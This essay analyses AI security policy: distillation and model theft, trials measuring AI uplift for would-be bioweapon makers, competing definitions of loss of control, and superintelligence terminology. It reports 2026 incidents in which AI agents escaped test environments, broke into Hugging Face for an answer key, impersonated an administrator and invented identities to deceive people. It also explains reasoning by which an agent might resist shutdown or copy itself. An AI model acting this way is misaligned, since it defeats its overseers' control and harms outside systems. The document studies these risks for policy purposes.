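Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Elbaum (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that Chinese firms' distillation of American models is a major reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed. On one public leaderboard, the American lead fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Chinese developers also do their own research, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from distillation.

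Elbaum illustrates the savings with a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison overstates the savings from distillation because the Stanford researchers started from Llama, so the $600 excludes the cost of training it. A student model still needs a good base model and many answers from the teacher model.

RAND lists distillation as one of its 38 routes, and its SL3 measures include monitoring for suspicious queries and limiting how many answers one account can request. These measures make copying slower and easier to notice, but they cannot stop it completely, because customers pay for the answers. The levels are much better suited to preventing theft of the exact model, which gives an attacker all its abilities and none of the developer's controls in a single operation. A developer that keeps its best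 model private can largely prevent distillation by outsiders, and theft then becomes the main danger.

Attackers can also use a model without copying its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that someone had gained access to its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. RAND's 2024 report did not cover the misuse of legitimate access, so a company could protect its weights at SL4 and still be exposed to this kind of misuse.

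In July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scheme to the research ideas behind the models. It lists 44 routes of attack and five "insight security levels", and calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". A developer decides which attackers an idea must be safe from, then looks up the protection probably needed. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

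## Uplift: measuring how much AI helps a would-be weapon maker

Developers protect model weights partly because a stolen model might help someone make a weapon. Analysts call this help uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. Uplift is the difference in ability between a group with the model and a group without it, so it depends equally on both groups.

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can complete a task with no help, 30 can do it with the internet, and 36 can do it with the internet and an AI model. The model adds 26 successes compared with no help, but only 6 compared with the internet. Most researchers compare against the internet because a would-be attacker already has a search engine. AI companies rely on this comparison too. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after scientists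 described getting such advice from chatbots, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information. That reply is incomplete, because a model might still save a novice months of finding and understanding that information.

Some developers compare their model with a rival one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the American company's Beam model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. The result was not statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, since withholding Beam would not make Kimi unavailable. But if five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the one before, each comparison shows only a small increase, while the total increase is 61 percent. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework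 avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

### RAND's twelve teams

In the summer of 2023, RAND tried to measure the difference. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

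Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's two average scores and took the square root, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. A plan that averaged 5 in one area and 1 in the other got 2.2, while a plan that averaged 3 in both got 3.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The result therefore describes 2023 models with their safeguards on.

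The evidence from Mouton and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond these models' abilities. They estimated that their study could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. Their published statistics imply that the true effect of a model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. They also wrote that their results could not rule out a risk.

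A study with few teams can miss a real effect. In a simplified example, four teams have only the internet, eight also have a model, and judges pass or fail each plan. The model doubles a team's chance of passing, from 25 to 50 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the researchers can report uplift if all four internet-only teams fail and at least six of the other eight pass. The chance of four failures is 32 percent and the chance of six or more passes is 14 percent, so both happen less than 5 percent of the time. The only other result that would count, one internet-only team passing along with all eight of the others, is much less likely. The study would therefore miss the doubling about 19 times in 20.

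RAND's nine-point scale captured more than a pass or fail would, but the teams also varied widely. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two that knew little about biology or AI came last and third from last. The third, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, had the highest score of all, 5.24, but fewer experts judged its plan, and RAND attributed the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model.

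### A more worried paper from RAND

The next year RAND published a much more alarming assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey argued that earlier assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually pick up by doing the work. One of their examples was the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011 without formal training.

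The two RAND papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brent and McKelvey looked at what models could explain and had no group working without one, so they could not say how much a model would help its users. The man in the Norwegian case succeeded without AI, which suggests that some untrained people are more capable than analysts assume. That would also raise the success rate of a comparison group without AI.

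Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio later took a similar view of laboratory skill in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They warned against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

### Better trials, mixed results

The largest measured gains come from work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). In three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

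The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A person answering a multiple-choice question can copy a model's answer, so this study partly measured how well the models did on the test. In a laboratory, the person also has to put the advice into practice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

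Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). But the model group did better on a cell-growing task (69 percent against 55 percent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

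This trial, too, was smaller than it needed to be. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, the range makes a very large gain from those models unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

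SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a DNA assembly task that 12 people using models had completed. The original count suggested that 56 had started with the right materials, a success rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which would raise the success rate at the hands-on stage to as much as 41 percent. Some of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

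Amazon ran the largest planning study on one of its models before releasing it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

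Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. This strict threshold guards against false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Only radiological weapons met it, and biological weapons showed the least uplift. Amazon then retrained the model, strengthened its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer met the threshold.

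As of December 2026, measured uplift is large for biology questions on a computer, uneven for planning attacks, and small and uncertain in the laboratory. The laboratory result matters most for whether someone could make a weapon, but it comes from models more than a year old. Most of these studies also test novices. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. The threat may come from scientists rather than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News's *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).

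### From a difference to a computing threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, a few months before RAND published its results. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order.

The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

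The phrase about non-experts kept the idea of uplift as a difference but left out the comparison group. A model might greatly lower the barrier for someone with no other help but barely lower it for someone with a search engine. The order also covered models whose developers had added safeguards, whereas RAND had tested models with their safeguards on.

Officials needed to say which companies had to report to the government, and they set computing thresholds that were not based on any uplift study. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than experts thought any existing model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

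A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

The order required companies to report the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model, but it did not require them to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Mouton and colleagues overstated the requirement when they described the order as making companies test that their systems could not be used to produce biological or nuclear weapons.

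President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That September, California passed a law that used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

### What the government tests now

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan set no computing threshold. It directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, to work with developers on evaluating national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening applies whether or not a buyer used AI to learn what to order, so it does not depend on measuring uplift.

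CAISI, since renamed, developed its first test with the company Scale AI in chemistry, a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored 67 percent. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but the test involved no novices. The scores measure how well models answer, and a novice might do no better with a correct answer than with a textbook.

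RAND has also moved toward testing models directly. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked on software to grade the laboratory instructions that models write. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents could operate specialized biology software. Such tests are much quicker than trials with people, and researchers can repeat them for every new model.

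In a March letter, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked GAO, Congress's auditor, how AI had changed violent extremists' ability to carry out attacks. In November, GAO reported that its investigators had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). This is good evidence that the chatbots' safeguards fail, but answering the committee's question would also require knowing how good a plan the same investigators could have written without a chatbot.

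### The weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapons are a special case because the government keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret. A company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, and officials cannot openly tell them. The Energy Department's laboratories have the knowledge and the clearances, and this kind of special access is the justification for having federal centers.

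Executive Order 14110 told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating whether AI could generate outputs that might represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats. In 2024 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting. That October a presidential memorandum called for systematic classified tests of nuclear and radiological risks. In November the Commerce Department set up a group to test models for national security risks, and ten Energy Department laboratories took part.

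The laboratories can also run uplift trials. Los Alamos published a small pilot in 2025 in which employees with no laboratory experience carried out a biology experiment, some using an AI model and others only the internet. The classified tests are harder to judge because the public has not seen the results and cannot tell whether anyone compared the models' users with people who had no model.

One public product of this work is a filter that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. Anthropic built it using a list from NNSA of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, and said in August 2025 that it was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. A physics student and a weapon maker may ask similar questions, so the list has to describe intent and context as well as subjects. Even a perfect filter would not measure uplift, because it identifies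 what people ask about, not how much the answers would help them.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the government finished the details in August. The government still had not published them in September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

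In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes having federal centers such as IDA's Center for Communications and Computing check the evaluations. She argues that these centers don't depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on the government, though, and the existing work with testing agencies that she counts as an advantage would also make them less independent of those agencies.

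*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would expand the role of the Energy Department's laboratories by having them help several agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on the department's categories for nuclear facilities.

### Why rules use substitutes

Each version of uplift in policy asks something different.

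| Form of the idea | What someone checks | Comparison with people who lack the model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 study | Scores of attack plans | Teams with only the internet |
| Definition in Executive Order 14110 | Whether a model could lower the barrier for non-experts | Implied but not specified |
| Computing threshold | Operations used in training | None |
| Scale and CAISI's chemistry test | Accuracy of a model's answers | None |
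| NNSA and Anthropic's filter | Signs of interest in nuclear weapons | None |
| OpenAI's "High" capability level | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Tools available in 2021 |

A company's capability level comes closest to the original idea, because it specifies a kind of user and a kind of help. Companies also use uplift trials to decide whether a model has reached a given level. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that this result helped lead Anthropic to put the model under stricter protections. But Anthropic ran the trial, chose the threshold and made the decision itself. It was not confident that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

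Officials have good reason not to write measured uplift into a rule. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks, during which two new models came out, and published the results six months later. If regulators waited for such a trial, they would always be judging an old model. A company also has to know beforehand whether a law applies to it, and it can calculate its computing use before training begins. A filter has to work even faster, while the conversation is going on.

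This is a strong argument for using a substitute to decide which models need a closer look, but a much weaker one for skipping that look. A computing threshold flags a large model that knows little biology and misses a small one trained to be good at it. Developers also keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing.

Amazon's study shows that testing a model's answers can give a very different result from testing the people who use it. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate the model's instructions as well as the plans. The experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction for 19 to 69 percent of the plans made with it, depending on which of the four kinds of weapon was involved. A rule based on the quality of the answers would have flagged all four kinds, although the model gave its users a material advantage with only one.

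## Loss of control: from AI safety research to emergency planning

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it. Such a system could cause harm without anyone wanting it to, whereas studies of uplift start from a person who wants a weapon.

The unintended goals come from how developers train frontier models. Developers reward behavior that scores well instead of writing goals into the model, and that behavior can differ from what they wanted. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task through many actions of its own) might learn to pass a software test by editing the test.

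The resistance follows from having a goal. Suppose a company sets an agent to keep a website online and later decides to switch the agent off. If keeping the site up is the agent's only goal, the shutdown is an obstacle, and the agent could get around it by copying itself to another server. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so resistance doesn't require hostility or a wish to live. Developers train models to accept being shut down, but researchers disagree about whether that training would hold in untested situations.

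*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the federal government would cope with a sudden AI threat, separated loss of control from two other dangers: a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In both cases a person is still directing the model, and a government can try to arrest, deter or bargain with that person. An ordinary accident involves neither a hostile person nor a system pursuing an unintended goal. When the Patriot battery in Iraq misclassified an American jet, for example, nothing in the system worked to stop the crew from turning it off.

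The categories overlap, since a thief could run a stolen model as an agent and then lose control of it. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI escaping, and a plan for catching runaway agents would not help with that. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes people handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer shape their own future. He warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment when we lose it".

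### Which failures count

In 2025 and 2026 several organizations wrote definitions for governments to use. Of these organizations, only RAND runs federal centers.

In July 2025, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) examined how companies and governments would handle such an emergency. That November, the AI safety organization Apollo Research published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), which grades failures by severity and duration.

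The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit, followed in February 2026 with *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). Its subtitle, "Indications & Warning", comes from military intelligence, where analysts list the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking and then watch for them. IST gave a short definition in its *Q&A* (2026). In the autumn, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control".

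| Source | Wording | Does a temporary failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues, RAND | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" | Yes, if it could have led to catastrophe |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A model diverges "from authorized constraints" until an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes" | Apparently, since only the top of its five levels describes corrective measures as ineffective |
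| Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research | Degrees of failure, graded by severity and persistence | Yes, as a lower degree |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" | No |
| CNAS | Agents outside human control that "pursue open-ended, evolving survival" | No, for a sovereign agent |

The International AI Safety Report is an assessment that experts write for governments. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopted the report's 2026 definition of loss of control for a framework on what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

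At the start of an incident, officials cannot know whether anyone will regain control. A definition that requires the loss to be permanent can therefore be applied only afterward, when an emergency plan is no longer much use. But if the definition covers every lapse, a chatbot that ignores an instruction counts as an emergency. Grading failures, as Apollo and IST do, is the most practical answer, although someone still has to decide at which grade the government steps in.

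*Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones by what they are trying to do. A persistent agent runs outside human control but still has a fixed goal, while a sovereign one pursues its own survival indefinitely, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent that compared itself with the report's checklist. The report lists seven capabilities. An agent that can keep itself hosted and change its own directives is minimally sovereign. The other five capabilities are acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

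Computer scientists had already been studying the economic side of loss of control. In March 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues) described systems that could "economically sustain and extend their own operation". An agent that earns money can rent its own servers, so cutting off its original owner's account would not stop it.

### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked real systems, according to Hermes's account of the CNAS report. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The agents were looking for an answer key, according to The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the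 Goal?* (2026), which called for stronger federal oversight.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more cases. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some edited under a username that copied an administrator's but replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people.

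These agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, using methods nobody had authorized. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on the Hugging Face break-in, points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, which somebody could have unplugged. The agents did not copy themselves or look for other machines. In CNAS's terms, they were persistent but not sovereign. The 2025 international definition does not count this as loss of control, because OpenAI had an obvious way to regain control. Yet Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of IST's report, described the incidents as "involving loss of control of frontier models".

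*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) offers a more useful vocabulary for reporting such events. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into systems and out of test environments, but none had fully escaped or infiltrated an organization as an insider.

### Planning for an emergency

Somani and colleagues found gaps at each stage of a response. Detection depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterward, and few outsiders check the results. A model may also behave differently in use than in a test, and anyone can modify an openly published model without being monitored. There is no agreed threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency, and companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate.

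An escaped AI model is hard to contain once it has had time to copy itself. Copying a one-terabyte model at 100 megabytes per second takes nearly three hours. If every copy made another every three hours and always found a suitable server, one model would become 256 after a day and about 65,000 after two. Real growth would be slower, because a frontier model needs several expensive chips and their owners would probably notice. But the potential for rapid growth explains why RAND's analysts thought that firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and that containment could fail if a system gained significant resources before anyone detected it.

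They recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and called for protections for employees who speak up and for validated safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

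RAND also rehearsed the government's response in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Participants played senior National Security Council officials advising the president during a cyberattack. Only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, did they learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motives. This order is realistic because an attack by an AI agent would at first look like one by a hostile state, and a government might retaliate against the wrong party before it learned the source.

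If ordinary containment failed, a government might consider something more drastic. In November 2025 Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that a country could in principle take alone and quickly:

- exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area
- shutting down the global internet
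- releasing specialized AI tools against the rogue system

None of the three options was reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), and all carried large uncertainties and the risk of catastrophic collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse would hit hospitals and power stations as well as data centers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion that produced it for the start of a war. An internet shutdown would disconnect the people trying to coordinate the response. The specialized tools would have to be both capable and controllable, and the first system had turned out not to be controllable. The paper's practical value is as an argument for acting early, because it undermines the assumption that somebody could always shut the system down.

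CNAS proposed a less dramatic model, a public-private body like the Conficker Working Group, which companies and researchers formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm. Copies of the worm looked for instructions at web addresses they generated by a fixed formula, so the group could predict the addresses and register them first. That tactic would not work against an agent that rewrites its own directives. The group also got rival companies to share information quickly, which is easier to copy. Hayum, Egan and Withers also wanted Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow", which assumes that some escapes will begin with a person's decision.

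### Where governments kept the term

Before any of these reports appeared, Executive Order 14110 mentioned models that evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order was revoked in January 2025.

The next month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. His examples were weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, which all involve people using AI. But the institute kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend.

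The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control. The AI Action Plan, published the following month, did call for research on controlling AI systems, to be led by the Pentagon's research agency.

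Since then federal officials have mostly approached the danger through cybersecurity. The classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measure how well models hack, a skill a model needs to break out of a secure environment. The tests cover only part of the danger because they don't measure whether a model would try to break out, and the agents in the 2026 incidents had not been told to attack outside systems.

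Official strategy also favors wider use of agents. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend and disrupt networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

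California kept the term "loss of control" in Senate Bill 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, but did not define it. The law requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The agents that stole passwords in 2026 hurt nobody, so that clause would not have required a report. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior. The law also protects employees who report dangers, as RAND recommended, but that protection was in the bill months before RAND's report came out.

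A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. It would require the Energy Department to run a mandatory testing program for advanced AI. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software errors. Stix and colleagues cited the bill and the California law as evidence that legislators had taken up the term, but objected that policymakers had no shared understanding of what it meant.

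European rules treat loss of control as a separate risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists it alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for an unspecified period. The Next Web reported in October that, after the 2026 disclosures, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the power to do so, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

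Researchers have also treated loss of control as a separate topic. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, covers assessment of the risk under its own heading, apart from the evaluation of systems in general.

### What national security practitioners thought

IST and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for limits on the most powerful AI, surveyed people who would have to respond to a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports on the survey of 111 policymakers, military planners and technical experts, conducted between late April and mid-July 2026. IST described it as the first unclassified survey of its kind.

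Respondents ranked speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI-driven threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They worried that the government depends so heavily on the AI industry's expertise that companies could steer their own regulation. Another main finding was that the government cannot verify what the leading laboratories claim about their models. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, similarly argues that developers retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Officials who must rely on a developer's word would have trouble detecting that control has been lost, which is RAND's first step.

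The project was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered how likely a bomb test was to cause a catastrophe during the Manhattan Project. The survey is less rigorous than this comparison suggests, because Compton's colleagues could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and no such calculation exists for AI. Opinions are the best available substitute, but a stated probability of losing control means little unless everyone has the same event in mind. Respondents could reasonably call it nearly certain if they count a brief escape from a test environment, or very unlikely if they count only a permanent loss.

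The sample is also small. Even if the 111 people had been drawn at random from the whole profession, a result of 50 percent could be off by about nine points either way. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the summer's incidents all came after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the answers.

An earlier RAND study had a similar problem because its experts answered in early 2025, more than a year before the escapes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and they had little optimism about what was feasible.

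### The case against the concept

Mueller and Snell (2026) argue that the idea of loss of control rests on "surprisingly weak foundations", because even writers who discuss it at length do not first establish what control is. They propose tying control to setting and achieving goals. On their account, a company that can switch off its agent but cannot make it follow instructions has only part of the control it wanted. The criticism applies to most of the definitions above, which describe oversight or constraints failing without saying how much of either existed beforehand.

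Other sceptics think the danger is real but the category unnecessary. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), security experts argue that familiar cybersecurity and policy measures can largely control the danger. The usual remedies for a stolen password, such as limiting what each account can reach, work whether a person or an agent uses it. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person with intentions and obscures other issues. One of his examples is a failure by OpenAI, which apparently knew about the wiki incident for months before disclosing it.

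Ritika Verma of IST answered the cybersecurity argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026). The laboratories quickly tightened their test environments after the summer's incidents, but she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. A stronger barrier helps only with agents behind it. Companies and governments are giving agents real passwords and real work outside any test environment, where the main protection is noticing when an agent does something it should not.

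The sceptics are right that most of the 2026 incidents called for better computer security, and officials could have responded to them without any theory of control. But this is a weaker argument against planning. The Pentagon's 1968 limits on accidental nuclear detonation also covered something that had never happened, but officials had defined it by a measurable yield. Emergency planners for AI could use a similarly plain definition, such as an agent running on computers its developer cannot shut down. That would cover the most dangerous cases without settling what control means.

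## Superintelligence: a technical term in strategy papers, law and executive orders

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe how much an AI system can do, whereas loss of control concerns whether people can still direct it. Researchers coined AGI and superintelligence for machines that did not exist, and strategists later used the terms to ask what governments should do before such machines arrive. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the name now also covers simple systems such as spam filters.

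### What researchers mean

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the usual modern definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

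Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it in the 2000s. It means a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has, but people disagree about how wide that range must be and how well the system must perform. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

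*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems separately by breadth and performance. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the top 1%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and the paper reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that does so across a wide range of tasks.

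Suppose a model does better than 95 percent of skilled programmers, 70 percent of legal researchers and 40 percent of people who plan large projects. It is an expert at programming, competent at legal research and not yet competent at planning. Whether it counts as general AI depends on which tasks the tester includes, and there is no agreed list.

### RAND's five problems

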